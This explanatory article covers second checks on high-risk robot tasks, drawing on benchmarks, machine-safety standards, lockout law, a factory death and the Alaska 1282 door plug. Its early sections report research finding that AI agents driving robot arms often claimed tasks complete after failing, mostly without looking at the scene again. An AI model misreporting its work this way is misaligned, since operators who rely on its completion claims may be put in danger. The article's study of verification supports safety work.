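# When a high-risk robot task needs a second check before it is marked complete

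## What marking a robot task complete means, and what a second check adds

A robot that does physical work changes something in the world and reports that the task is done. The people and machines that come next usually see only the report. When the work is dangerous, somebody has to decide whether the robot's report is enough, or whether another machine or a person should confirm the result first.

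Closing a task means recording it as complete, so that the next step, person or machine relies on that record. Suppose a robot arm shuts the drain valve on a gas line and tightens it to a set torque, and its software then marks the job complete. An operator in the control room, who cannot see the valve, opens the supply and lets high-pressure gas into the line. The scheduling system sends a technician to the next job, two metres away. A planner takes the valve off the month's maintenance list. All of them rely on a single entry, and if the valve is a quarter turn loose, nothing prompts any of them to check it.

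Human crews also have rules for marking work complete. NHS Lothian's *Procedure for Pressure Systems work requiring a PTW* (2023) requires the person in charge of a job at the Scottish health board to confirm to a separate authorised person that the work is complete. The person in charge then signs off the permit to work (PTW), takes a padlock off the box that holds the isolation keys, and hands the job back.

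The Piper Alpha disaster shows how heavily people rely on what they know about the state of a job. *Gas Condensate Reinjection Pump Leak* (Marsh, 2023) records that an explosion and fire on the North Sea oil platform killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. A crew had removed the relief valve from a standby pump and closed the open pipe with a blank flange. That job ran under a separate permit from other work on the same pump, and nobody tested the flange for leaks, according to IChemE's *Loss Prevention Bulletin 261*. Operators who did not know the valve was missing restarted the pump. Most likely, the loose flange then leaked, out of easy sight of the pump, and a flame or spark ignited the vapour, according to AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history*. The operators acted on incomplete information about the relief valve job, which was still open and had not been falsely marked complete.

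### Safe motion, a good result, and permission to go on

People often run together three things that stand between the robot's last movement and gas in the line.

Safety functions stop the robot from hurting someone while it moves. They include limits on speed and force, and sensors that halt the arm when a person comes near. An arm can respect every one of them and still leave the valve loose. The separation is easy to see in the laboratory of Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RUIBench*, a set of 30 manipulation tasks for AI agents that control robot arms. Their real arm stops when its joint positions, joint speeds or tracking error exceed set limits. Whether the task succeeded is a separate judgement, which a human operator makes after each trial against a written criterion. (The same operator can also pause the arm for safety, so one person may well hold both jobs.)

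The check on the result tests whether the valve is tight. Checking each step is a poor substitute, because a robot can grasp and place objects well without doing what the instruction asked. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after every grasp and placement, and these agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time. Yet the share of failed trials that the agent declared complete fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

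Permission to go on depends on the whole situation, so a good result is necessary but often not sufficient. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, requires the permit's originator to declare that equipment is ready for normal use before it returns to service (*Permits to work*, 2025). The originator may rightly refuse even if the valve is tight, because another crew has the same line open further down.

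### Four outcomes and three kinds of checker

A check on the result has four possible outcomes. Accepting a tight valve is a true completion. Accepting a loose valve is a false completion, meaning the task is marked complete although the physical result is missing. Rejecting a loose valve is a true alarm, and rejecting a tight one is a false alarm.

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of the programs that score robots in simulation, describes how the two errors arise. A scoring program ends the trial at the first state it accepts, so a robot that only passes through that state still gets credit. A robot gets no credit if it reaches the goal by a route that the instruction allows but the program does not. An error similar to the first can occur with the valve. If the thread binds, the torque sensor can briefly read the target value while the valve is still open.

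The robot itself is the easiest checker to use, but the evidence on how well it does this is discouraging. Bai and colleagues tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, as robot controllers in simulation. Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed trials by claiming completion, and Codex 70.9%. Of all their completion claims, 26.0% of Claude Code's and 21.8% of Codex's were false. The agents made most of these false claims without looking at the scene again. *RoboARCade* (2026), another benchmark for such agents, reports similar or worse results. Across six agent set-ups, between 33% and 63% of the trials that the agent ended as complete were unsolved.

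A second verifier is a person, sensor or model, other than the one that did the work, that judges whether the task achieved its intended result. It need not be very different from the first. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, the model that also drives Codex, the last camera images before each claim of completion, in a fresh context without the task history. It caught 80.9% of Codex's false claims and 70.2% of Claude Code's. The failure was often visible in the images, so much of the problem was apparently in how the agents used them.

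Human sign-off is a rule that a task stays open until a named person confirms the result. If that person doesn't respond, a gas line, for example, stays empty. A human can also serve as an ordinary second verifier, such as a colleague who glances at a screen and objects if something looks wrong. In that case, the task can be marked complete even if the colleague never responds.

### Why an arm carries on with nothing in its grip

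Many learned robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images, a written instruction and readings from the arm's joints and gripper into movements. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, January 2026) describes a characteristic failure of these models, in which the arm drops an object on the way to a basket, continues to the basket as if it still held the object, and stops. The paper calls this false completion and defines it as the controller treating the task as finished while the camera images show that the goal is unmet. "Finished" here means that the arm's actions have more or less stopped changing. The controller sends no message, so the task is falsely recorded as complete when other software interprets the stopped arm as a finished job.

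Their explanation is that the controller relies too much on its internal readings and too little on its cameras. To test this, they ran π0, a widely studied controller, on a real task of picking up a cup. They made the gripper close too early, so that the readings matched a successful grasp while the cup stayed on the table. In 46 of 50 trials, the arm went on to the goal without the cup. When they blanked out the internal readings, the arm did this in 17 of 50 trials and went back for the cup in the other 33.

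So the internal readings seem to be a cause, at least in this task, but they can't be the only one, because a third of the trials still went wrong without them. Blanking them out isn't a solution either, because it lowered success in normal runs from 70% to 40%. Li and colleagues instead added a separate vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. It processes images of the scene at intervals during the task, and its internal representation of the scene strengthens the visual side of the controller.

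They then tested the system in simulation under three disturbances, without changing the instruction. In the object drop, the simulator forces the gripper open after it has held something for a set time. In the distractor swap, the target and a similar-looking object trade places. In the relayout, the target and its destination move.

| Disturbance | π0 | ReViP, small VLM | ReViP, large VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
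| Object drop (5 tasks) | 38% | 62% | 65% |
| Distractor swap (2 tasks) | 15% | 37% | 39% |
| Relayout (1 task) | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| All 8 tasks | 36% | 59% | 62% |

In trials on a real arm with a drop in the middle of the task, π0 succeeded in 4 of 10 with a cup and 3 of 10 with a toy and a drawer, while ReViP succeeded in 8 and 7. These success rates don't measure how many false completions ReViP removed, because a trial counts as a failure whether the arm detected the drop and then failed the second grasp or carried on regardless. The gain makes it likely that ReViP removed a fair number.

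A robot whose wrench has slipped off the valve may have joint readings much like those of a robot that has finished the job. If the self-check relies on those readings, a second check that also relies on them will tend to pass the same failures. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, measured this in simulation, using trials that had passed a robot's own check based only on the arm's internal readings. In a peg-insertion task, a detector using joint movements caught 65% of the failures the self-check had missed, while one using a camera image caught 94%. Bedi considers the 65% figure optimistic because the simulated sensors had no noise.

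A check that uses a camera can also be wrong. In one case in *FailBench* (2026), a robot dropped an apple while carrying it to a bowl, but the AI judge's verification step recorded the apple as inside the bowl.

### A thousand tasks

Some arithmetic shows what a second check buys. The numbers are illustrative. Of 1,000 tasks, 50 fail. The robot's self-check accepts all 950 good results and also passes 30% of the failures, so the robot closes 15 tasks falsely. (If it passed failures at the rate of Claude Code in the tests above, that would be 41.)

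If a second verifier also misses 30% of failures, how much it helps depends on its independence, the degree to which its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If they are entirely unrelated, it misses 30% of the 15 failures the first one missed, which leaves 4.5. If it makes exactly the same errors, all 15 remain. Most real pairs of verifiers fall somewhere in between.

If the second verifier also rejects 10% of good results, it raises 95 false alarms and catches at most 10.5 real failures. Someone has to walk out to about 105 valves to find ten or eleven loose ones. The last two rows of the table use the rates that Bai and colleagues measured for their fresh judge.

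| Second check | False completions left | Real catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Same errors as the self-check | 15 | 0 | 95 |
| Independent errors | 4.5 | 10.5 | 95 |
| Judge's rates on Claude Code's claims | 4.5 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Judge's rates on Codex's claims | 2.9 | 12.1 | 12 |

The measured rates are much better than the invented ones, and they already reflect shared errors, because the judge saw only claims that the agents had made. But they come from 23 simulated tasks whose outcomes are visible in the final images. Bai and colleagues left out six tasks where the outcome is hard to see and the judge rejected many good results. One of the six was screwing in a light bulb, which is about the closest task in their benchmark to tightening a valve.

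A second check is worth having only if its catches prevent more harm than its false alarms cause. Let H be the harm from one false completion and C the harm from one false alarm. If the errors are independent, 10.5 × H must exceed 95 × C, so a false completion has to be at least nine times as bad as a false alarm, even before counting the resources needed to run the check. The check becomes harder to justify as the robot improves, unless H is very large. If only 5 of the 1,000 tasks failed, the same verifier would make about one real catch for every 95 false alarms.

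How large H is depends on what happens next, which is why factories grade risk formally. Even when nobody is in danger, the two errors can have unequal consequences. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, a Google DeepMind study, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) introduced errors into the verdicts of a success detector that told a robot's planner when a step was done. An error rate of 10% did no damage. At higher rates, false completions cut the robot's success drastically, probably because the planner moved on to the next step, while false alarms did only moderate harm. Hu and colleagues caution that their artificial errors were independent from moment to moment, so a detector that wrongly rejected a finished step would soon accept it. A real detector might keep rejecting it for a long time.

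Researchers often combine a checker's two error rates into balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good results it accepts and the share of failures it rejects. Guessing scores 0.50. Plain accuracy can be misleading when failures are rare. A checker that accepted all 1,000 tasks without looking would be right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.50. On Bedi's peg task, balanced accuracy works out to 0.73 for the joint-movement detector and 0.96 for the camera detector.

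Balanced accuracy doesn't show how a verifier trades missed failures against false alarms, though. The second verifier in the example catches 70% of failures and accepts 90% of good results, for a balanced accuracy of 0.80. A stricter one that catches 90% and accepts 70% also scores 0.80. With independent errors, the stricter one would catch 13.5 of the 15 false completions and raise 285 false alarms, which is three more catches and 190 more wasted trips than with the example verifier. The change is worthwhile only if one false completion does more harm than about 63 false alarms. That may well be true of a loose valve on a high-pressure gas line, but it isn't true of a badly folded T-shirt.

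## Industrial robot cells: grading the risk, the human reset and the law

An industrial robot usually works in a cell, a fenced area whose doors and light beams stop the machinery when somebody comes in. Engineers who design cells have a standard method for grading how badly a machine could hurt someone, and this method is a natural starting point for deciding which tasks need a second check. Cells also already use a form of human confirmation, since a person often has to confirm that nobody is inside before the robot can move again after a safety stop. Both practices are meant to protect people, and they address only indirectly whether the robot did its job.

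### The risk graph

ISO 13849-1, the international standard for safety-related control systems, covers safety functions, such as cutting the power to an arm when someone opens the cell door. Before building such a function, engineers must decide how reliable it has to be. They do this with a risk graph, which consists of three questions about the hazard, according to the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers (IFA, 2017).

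Severity is S1 for a slight injury that normally heals, and S2 for death or an injury that normally doesn't heal. Exposure is F2 if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there, and F1 otherwise. Entries by different people are counted together. Avoidance is P1 if a person could get out of the way under specific conditions, such as when the machine moves slowly during setup, and P2 if escape is scarcely possible.

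The answers lead to one of five required performance levels, from a to e.

| Severity | Exposure | Escape possible (P1) | Escape scarcely possible (P2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight (S1) | Rare or short (F1) | a | b |
| Slight (S1) | Frequent or long (F2) | b | c |
| Serious (S2) | Rare or short (F1) | c | d |
| Serious (S2) | Frequent or long (F2) | d | e |

Each level limits how often the safety function may fail dangerously. Level a allows fewer than one such failure in 10,000 hours of operation, and level e fewer than one in 10 million.

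DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) explains that the current edition of the standard gives more guidance on judging whether people can avoid the danger. Engineers must choose P2 if the danger arises too fast, people have no room to escape, or they can't perceive the danger. Unskilled users and complicated controls justify P2 only in combination with other unfavourable factors. Engineers may also lower the final level by one step if the hazardous event is unlikely, but they must justify and document that decision.

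IFA also warns about using accident records to argue for a lower level. Having few accidents on similar machines doesn't show that their safeguards are stronger than necessary, because nobody can predict what would happen with weaker ones. Likewise, a year without false completions at a plant doesn't by itself show that the second check is unnecessary, since the check may be the reason there were none.

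### Two tasks on the graph

Suppose a worker in a car plant has to enter a welding cell to free a jammed part. If the arm starts up while the worker is inside, it could crush them, so severity is S2. The worker goes in ten times in an eight-hour shift, for two minutes each time. That is one entry every 48 minutes and about 4% of the shift, so exposure is F1. The arm is fast and there is little room to dodge it, so avoidance is P2. The function that keeps the arm still therefore needs level d. If each entry took three minutes, the worker would spend just over 6% of the shift inside, so exposure would become F2 and the required level would rise to e.

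In the other task, from the previous section, a robot arm shuts the drain valve on a gas line and marks the job complete. Suppose the arm is small and slow, so the worst it can do to a bystander is bruise a hand (S1). Technicians pass by twice a shift (F1) and can easily step back (P1). The arm's safety functions then need only level a, the lowest, even though a loose valve that the robot has marked as tight could kill someone.

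An engineer could grade the escaping gas instead of the arm. Severity would then be S2. A technician who spends half the shift working two metres away gives F2, and gas that bursts out without warning gives P2, so the result is level e. That level would apply to a safety function, perhaps a pressure sensor that keeps the supply shut until the line has held a test pressure. Such a sensor is a second verifier, and one that is independent of the arm. (If the plant expects to need the function less than once a year, ISO 13849-1 refers engineers to another family of standards, IEC 61508.)

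So the method can lead to a second check, but only if somebody counts a false completion as a hazard. Someone listing the dangers of a robot arm will think of the arm hitting people, and may well list nothing else.

### What makes a finished task high-risk

Three further facts about a finished task matter for a second check, and the risk graph has no place for them.

One factor is whether the error is visible afterwards. The standard includes a related point, whether a person can see the danger in time to jump aside. But a completion error may remain for weeks before it becomes dangerous, so it also matters whether anyone would notice it during normal work. The worker at the next station will easily see that a car door hangs crooked, but a valve that is a quarter turn loose looks much like a tight one.

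Whether someone can undo the error also matters. A robot that puts a box on the wrong shelf can move it back, but a hole drilled in the wrong place in a pressure vessel is permanent. For many tasks, whether the error can be undone depends on when someone catches it. Anyone with a wrench can fix a loose gas valve in a minute, but only before the gas is turned on.

That moment depends on what closing the task allows. It may release energy, as with the gas, let workers into an area that was off limits, or send a product to the customer. If closing the task allows nothing dangerous, a false completion is usually only a nuisance.

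A task can then be defined as high-risk if a false completion could cause death or lasting injury, closing the task exposes people to that harm, and nobody is likely to notice and correct the error in time. How often people are exposed still matters because it affects H, the expected harm from one false completion, but a task can qualify even if only one person is ever exposed.

| Task | Worst likely harm from a false completion | What follows once the task is closed | Would anyone notice in time? | High-risk? |
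|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting a drain valve on a gas line | Death | High-pressure gas enters the line | Probably not | Yes |
| Stacking heavy boxes on a high rack | Death | People walk underneath | Only if the stack visibly leans | Yes, unless the aisle stays closed |
| Hanging a door on a car body | Minor injury | The body moves to the next station | Yes | No |
| Folding a T-shirt | None | The shirt goes on a shelf | Yes | No |

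In the example of the boxes, the warehouse could keep people out of the aisle instead of adding a second check, which would change what closing the task allows to happen next. Like the severity question on the risk graph, the definition covers only injuries. A company may also want a second check on work that could ruin a very expensive product, but that is a commercial decision. Some industries, such as aviation, keep fixed lists of critical work instead of grading each case.

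### The human who resets the robot

When someone opens the door of a cell or breaks a light beam, the robot makes a protective stop. Someone could still be inside after the door is closed, so a cell that people can walk into usually needs a manual reset, in which a person outside confirms that the danger zone is empty.

ISO 13849-1 requires the reset to have its own hand-operated device, usually a button, which works only if all the safeguards are in order. The button must be outside the danger zone, in a safe place where the operator can clearly see whether anyone is inside. The operator must press it deliberately. According to the documentation for PLCnext, an industrial control system, the reset takes effect when the operator releases the button. The current edition of the standard requires the controller to detect a change in the signal, which DGUV links to preventing misuse. A button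 that someone has taped down sends a constant signal, so it can't keep resetting the cell.

These requirements cover where the operator stands and what the operator can see. They don't specify a rank or qualification, so the employer decides who may press the button.

A reset must not start any motion. It only makes the controller ready to accept a separate start command. The operator who presses reset has confirmed that the cell is empty, but not necessarily that the parts are in place and the robot should run. Separating reset from start also leaves some time to correct a mistake. If the operator has overlooked a colleague behind a pillar, the colleague can still shout before anyone presses start.

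The human reset is weakest when the operator cannot see the whole cell. In a large cell, machinery can hide a person completely, and the standard then calls for a special procedure. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft standard on machines that a whole person can get inside, covers options including sensors that detect people, functions that block the reset, and a sequence of resets within a time limit. In a typical sequence, the operator walks in, presses a button where the hidden corner is visible, then leaves and presses another button outside within a set time. Resetting from a distance makes the problem worse. DGUV notes that the standard now limits remote access by default, so that nobody can endanger people who have gone unnoticed in the zone.

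The reset is a human sign-off in a narrow sense. The person has to look at the cell itself, not just at a screen that shows "door closed". A plant could have someone check the result of a task in the same way, but that person would need a place to see the result from, and there may be none for a quarter turn on a valve.

The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes an accident that shows what can happen without a reset. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then sent the signal that the robot's program was waiting for, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker.

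### Lockout and the death of Regina Elsea

US law requires stronger protection than a reset button when people service or maintain a machine that could start unexpectedly. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (29 CFR 1910.147) requires workers to shut the machine down, cut it off from its energy sources and lock the switches or valves that isolate it. They must then make any stored energy safe and verify that the machine is de-energized before they start work. Push buttons and selector switches don't count as isolating devices, so pressing stop on a robot's control panel isn't lockout. The regulation exempts minor routine adjustments during production if other measures protect the workers effectively.

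Before energy is restored, the workers who applied the locks must inspect the area to make sure loose items are gone and the machine's parts are "operationally intact". They must also check that everyone is out or in a safe position. Each worker then removes their own lock, and the people who work with the machine must be told the locks are off before it starts. When a crew works together, every member puts a personal lock on a shared lockbox or similar device, so nobody can restore power until every lock is off.

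If a worker has gone home and left a lock behind, the employer may remove it only after verifying that the worker has left the site and making all reasonable efforts to reach them. The worker must also know about the removal before starting work again.

Lockout works well as a sign-off because each worker confirms that they themselves are out of the robot cell, and they are less likely to be wrong about that than a supervisor counting heads.

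None of this protected Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker at Ajin USA, which makes metal parts for Hyundai and Kia cars in Cusseta, Alabama. On 18 June 2016 her assembly line stopped. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016), she and three co-workers entered a robotic station to clear a sensor fault, and the robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. The department cited Ajin for failing to use procedures that would have kept the machinery from starting and for failing to provide locks.

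Ajin had lockout procedures, and it knew that its supervisors had not enforced them effectively for at least two years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* reports that in the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells at least five times without locking anything out, in front of supervisors who did nothing, and supervisors themselves entered twice without following the procedure. Nobody in the cell with Elsea had locked out the machinery. In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of the lockout standard. The court imposed a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate, and three years of probation under an outside auditor.

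On the risk graph, a cell like this would get level d or e. The injury is fatal and a person inside has almost no chance of escape, so the choice between the two levels depends only on how often people enter. But however reliable the controls were, they would not have made up for the missing locks.

The accident bears on the value of a second human check, although it was not a false completion, because the workers had not reported the job as done. Other people on hand could have objected and had the authority to stop the work, but they had apparently become used to the same shortcut as the workers. David Michaels, then head of OSHA, also pointed to the car makers' production targets, which often kept suppliers' staff at work six and sometimes seven days a week. A second verifier under the same pressure as the first has little independence, even if the two never speak to each other. A lock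 doesn't have this weakness once it is on, but it still depends on someone applying it.

Lockout is a weak check on the quality of the work. The closest it comes to checking quality is the inspection for intact parts, which the people who did the job carry out themselves. OSHA does require an authorised employee who doesn't use a given procedure to inspect, at least once a year, whether others follow it. That inspection covers the procedure in general, and no second person has to look at any individual repair.

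### When stopping isn't safe

A rule that a robot must wait for a human works only if the robot can wait safely. In a safe waiting state, the robot and its surroundings can stay as they are without added danger until someone responds. This is simple for a caged arm that is holding nothing, because the drive stops the arm and a mechanical brake can then hold it in place all weekend.

Stopping a robot safely is harder when it is holding a load. IFA distinguishes between a stop that cuts the energy to the motor and one in which the motor stands still but resists outside forces. The first kind is safer against unexpected motion, but the arm or its load can fall if nothing else holds the arm up. Engineers therefore have to specify how a machine behaves when it loses energy, and may add mechanical brakes, or valves that trap the pressure in a cylinder. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy,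 reports that under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, a normal stop should be safe, which includes the robot not unintentionally releasing its load.

A two-legged robot has no such easy option, because it needs power to balance. Mint reports that some models now weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and a safety engineer told the newspaper that a robot that loses power can fall and crush someone. Makers said they knew of no serious injury so far. Neura Robotics has designed its 176-pound humanoid to try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, to collapse onto itself. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robot's arms on a wheeled base with the heavy parts at the bottom.

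An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is working on the consequences of humanoids losing stability and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. Until then, makers have to devise their own solutions. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

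Before asking a human to sign off, a biped should get into a position that needs no power, such as sitting down or hanging in a dock, so that a slow answer doesn't add to the danger. The work also needs to be safe to leave. An empty gas line can be left indefinitely until an inspector checks it, but not a heavy panel hanging from two of its eight bolts. Some conditions get worse over time. If stored energy could build up again during a repair, OSHA requires workers to keep verifying that the machine is isolated until the repair is done or the energy can no longer build up.

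If the robot can't wait safely, an immediate sensor check may be better than a careful human check that takes twenty minutes. The plant can also have a person make the decision before the robot begins the step that it can't safely interrupt. Driverless cars have a similar problem when they stop in traffic to wait for help.

### What the standards and the law require

Standards can have legal effect in the European Union, even though they aren't laws. If the EU has listed a standard for a type of machine in its Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows that standard can presume that the machine meets the essential legal safety requirements.

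ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 that covers complete robot cells, has a chapter on verification and validation. Its headings concern guards, protective devices, the settings of safety functions, and the limits on how hard a robot may touch a person. The chapter deals with verifying the cell and doesn't appear to cover checking whether a particular weld or valve turned out right. The standard also excludes some of the situations in which a false completion would be worst: medical robots, robots that serve the public, and the hazards of potentially explosive environments, which might well include a gas line.

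OSHA's manual recommends that the company that installed the robots carry out acceptance tests on site, and that the user verify them, before a new cell first starts up. The user's verification resembles a second check on a finished job, but the job is building the cell, and the check happens only once.

The EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires machines whose behaviour evolves by itself to stay within their defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Safety components that use machine learning to evolve their own behaviour need an assessment by an outside body before they go on sale. Autonomous mobile machines must have, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from a distance, stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe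 position. The supervisor may do this only when able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, much like the operator at the reset button. None of these rules requires anyone to confirm that the machine finished its work.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state. A stop button that only cuts the power would not leave a standing biped in a safe state.

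Paragraph 5 of the article does contain a two-person rule, but it covers only the remote biometric identification systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, such as cameras that pick out faces in a crowd, so it does not apply to robots finishing tasks. Nobody may act on an identification by one of these systems unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

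The duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, will also apply later than the EU first planned. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

An AI model that decides whether gas may enter a line could conceivably count as a safety component, because its failure would endanger people. If Article 14 applied to such a model, a person would have to be able to oversee and overrule it, but would not have to confirm each decision. DGUV points out that the software chapter of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for AI, so that standard would give engineers little help either.

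None of these standards and laws appears to contain a general requirement for a second check that a robot has completed its task. Their closest requirement is to assess and reduce risks, which may lead an engineer to install a device such as the pressure sensor on the gas line. A plant that wants a person to check the valve before the gas comes on will normally have to write that rule into its own procedures.

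## Aircraft maintenance: the work that a second inspector must pass

Civil aviation already has the kind of rule that robot standards lack. After certain jobs on an airliner, a second qualified person has to inspect the result before the plane flies. The industry calls these jobs required inspection items. Boeing's factories have a similar system, but it failed on a 737 that lost part of its cabin wall in January 2024. Workers had closed a panel without its bolts, and nobody had inspected it.

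### How an airline writes its list

eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, part of the US government's online collection of federal regulations, requires every airline to list in its maintenance manual the work that must be inspected. The list must include at least all work that, if done badly or with the wrong parts, could cause a failure, malfunction or defect that endangers the aircraft. *AC 120 16E CHG 1*, from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), advised airlines to tailor their maintenance programmes to their own operations, so the lists may well differ between airlines.

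The test depends only on the consequences of an error. Reconnecting the cables to the elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down, goes on the list because crossed cables could crash the plane, while replacing a reading lamp does not. The cable job stays on the list even if the mechanic has done it 500 times without a mistake. Unlike the risk graph for robot cells, the test leaves out exposure and the possibility of escape, which passengers in a falling aircraft don't have.

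Nobody may carry out a required inspection of their own work. The inspector must be trained and authorised for that inspection, and must be supervised by an inspection unit while doing it. The airline must keep inspection and maintenance in separate parts of the organisation, up to the level of the manager responsible for both. Only that manager or the inspection unit's own supervisors may overrule an inspector, so a maintenance supervisor facing a departure deadline can't pass a job that the inspector has rejected. The manual must also include procedures for reinspecting rejected work after it is redone, and for making sure that a shift change doesn't leave work or inspections unfinished.

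### The European rule on catching errors

The European Union's rules for aircraft maintenance organisations, known as Part-145, allow more choice. Paragraph 145.A.48 requires an error-capturing method after every critical maintenance task. Independent inspection is one such method, according to the guidance in *EASA Part 145 Performance of Maintenance EASA.145.A.48 R0* (2020), a copy of the rule from the training firm Sassofia. The organisation may instead need a functional test, a check that the controls are correctly adjusted, or several methods together, depending on the work and how much it disturbed the system.

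Britain has kept a version of this rule. UK CAA's *AMC2 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance*, guidance from the Civil Aviation Authority, names four groups of tasks that an organisation must review as possibly critical:

- work that may affect control of the flight path, such as installing or adjusting flight controls
- work on stability systems, such as the autopilot and fuel transfer
- work that may affect thrust, including installing engines, propellers and rotors
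- overhauling, calibrating or adjusting engines, propellers, transmissions and gearboxes

None of these groups obviously includes a panel in the cabin wall. However, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in responding to comments on its draft rule, also linked critical tasks to the disturbance maintenance causes to a system. A job that is harmless in itself can disturb something important.

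UK CAA's *AMC4 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance* sets out how an independent inspection works. The person who did or supervised the job remains fully responsible for it. A second person, with training and experience in that particular inspection, checks the result and confirms that it has no defects. Only then may the first person sign off the job, and the work card should identify both people. After work on flight controls, the inspector should look at every part that was disconnected or disturbed and move the controls through their full range. The inspector should also watch whether the surfaces move the right way, because controls with crossed cables can move smoothly.

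Unlike the American rule, the British guidance allows the person who did the work to inspect it again, but only when unforeseen circumstances leave just one person available. The circumstances don't count as unforeseen if the organisation hasn't assigned a suitable second person to that station or shift. The exception might therefore cover a mechanic whose colleague falls ill at a remote airport, but it would not cover an airline that always staffs the night shift with one mechanic.

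### The door plug on flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282 was climbing away from Portland, Oregon, when its left door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit opening, came off at about 14,830 feet. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. Alaska had received the Boeing 737-9 only about three months earlier. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the accident to the factory.

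Twelve fittings on the plug sit behind pads on the door frame and keep the plug from moving outward. The plug can leave the frame only if it first slides up far enough to clear the pads, and four bolts prevent this. Two, the vertical movement arrestor bolts, are at the bottom of the plug, and two are in guide tracks at the top. Either bottom bolt alone would have stopped the upward movement, and the two top bolts alone would have limited it enough to keep the plug in place. All four were missing. The holes showed no damage from bolts tearing out, but faint outlines of washers around the upper holes indicated that hardware had once been there.

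The plug then crept upward over many flights. Even when it was at its highest position, the gap around it was only about half an inch larger than normal, so the NTSB concluded that a pilot walking around the plane couldn't readily have noticed the difference.

Boeing had opened the plug because of five damaged rivets in the frame next to it. Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage, had to replace the rivets because one of its suppliers had installed them. On 6 September 2023, a contract mechanic and a contract quality inspector working for Spirit both signed off the replacement as complete. Boeing's quality staff then found that someone had painted over the rivets instead of replacing them. Spirit later said that the mechanic had confused the plane with another one.

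Replacing the rivets properly meant opening the plug, which only Boeing's workers were allowed to do. Boeing's procedure required a removal record whenever someone disturbed an installation that inspectors had already accepted. The record would have cancelled the earlier acceptance, listed the steps for putting everything back, and specified who had to sign for them, including a quality inspector. Someone wrote in Boeing's tracking system on 17 September that "a removal needs to [be] written first".

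The plug was open by about eleven the next morning, but the NTSB found no removal record. The only member of the door team who had experience opening these plugs was on leave. None of the workers who gave statements said they knew who had opened the plug.

Somebody closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when no one from the door team was on duty. At about 18:39, Boeing workers who were discussing how to restore the cabin interior shared a photograph of the plug. The photograph shows the plug in place and three of the four bolt positions empty, with the fourth out of view.

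On 20 September, a Boeing inspector gave the final sign-off for the plan that included the rivet repair. By then, cabin panels covered the plug. She told the investigators that for the sign-off she had only verified that others had signed for the steps, and had not looked at the aeroplane. The rivet repair was finished, and without a removal record there was no open task for closing the plug and no requirement to inspect it.

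### Why the trigger has to be physical

The US rule on required inspections covers airlines, so it didn't apply to this factory work. Boeing had its own second check, but it depended on the removal record, which the person who opened the plug normally created. Without that record, there were no instructions for refitting the bolts and no inspection that would have shown they were missing. This could happen even if the inspector was completely independent of the mechanic, because the request for an inspection still depended on the mechanic.

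An inspection that depends on a record will not happen if the record is missing. The physical event should trigger the inspection instead, so that moving the plug requires one even if nobody records the move.

Boeing and Spirit have designed two extra devices that would hold the plug down even without the bolts. Workers couldn't install the cabin panels unless the devices were engaged, and lanyards would leave any removed bolts hanging in plain sight. In May 2025, Boeing was still working on certification and expected to fit the devices to new aircraft in 2026. Meanwhile, the FAA has approved production plans that add an inspection of the plugs and their bolts on every new aircraft that has them, whether or not anyone has opened a plug.

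Boeing has also changed its production software so that only people who have completed extra training can start a removal record. This may improve the records, but it doesn't detect missing ones. It could make missing records more likely if an untrained worker opens something and doesn't ask a trained colleague to start the record.

It is unclear how often workers had previously opened plugs without a record. Boeing's files show 62 documented openings or removals since 2018, on 28 aircraft, all with the required paperwork, but they can't show openings that nobody recorded. More reassuringly, after the accident the FAA ordered inspections that affected 171 aircraft, and every plane inspected had its bolts in place.

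### A robot that opens a panel along the way

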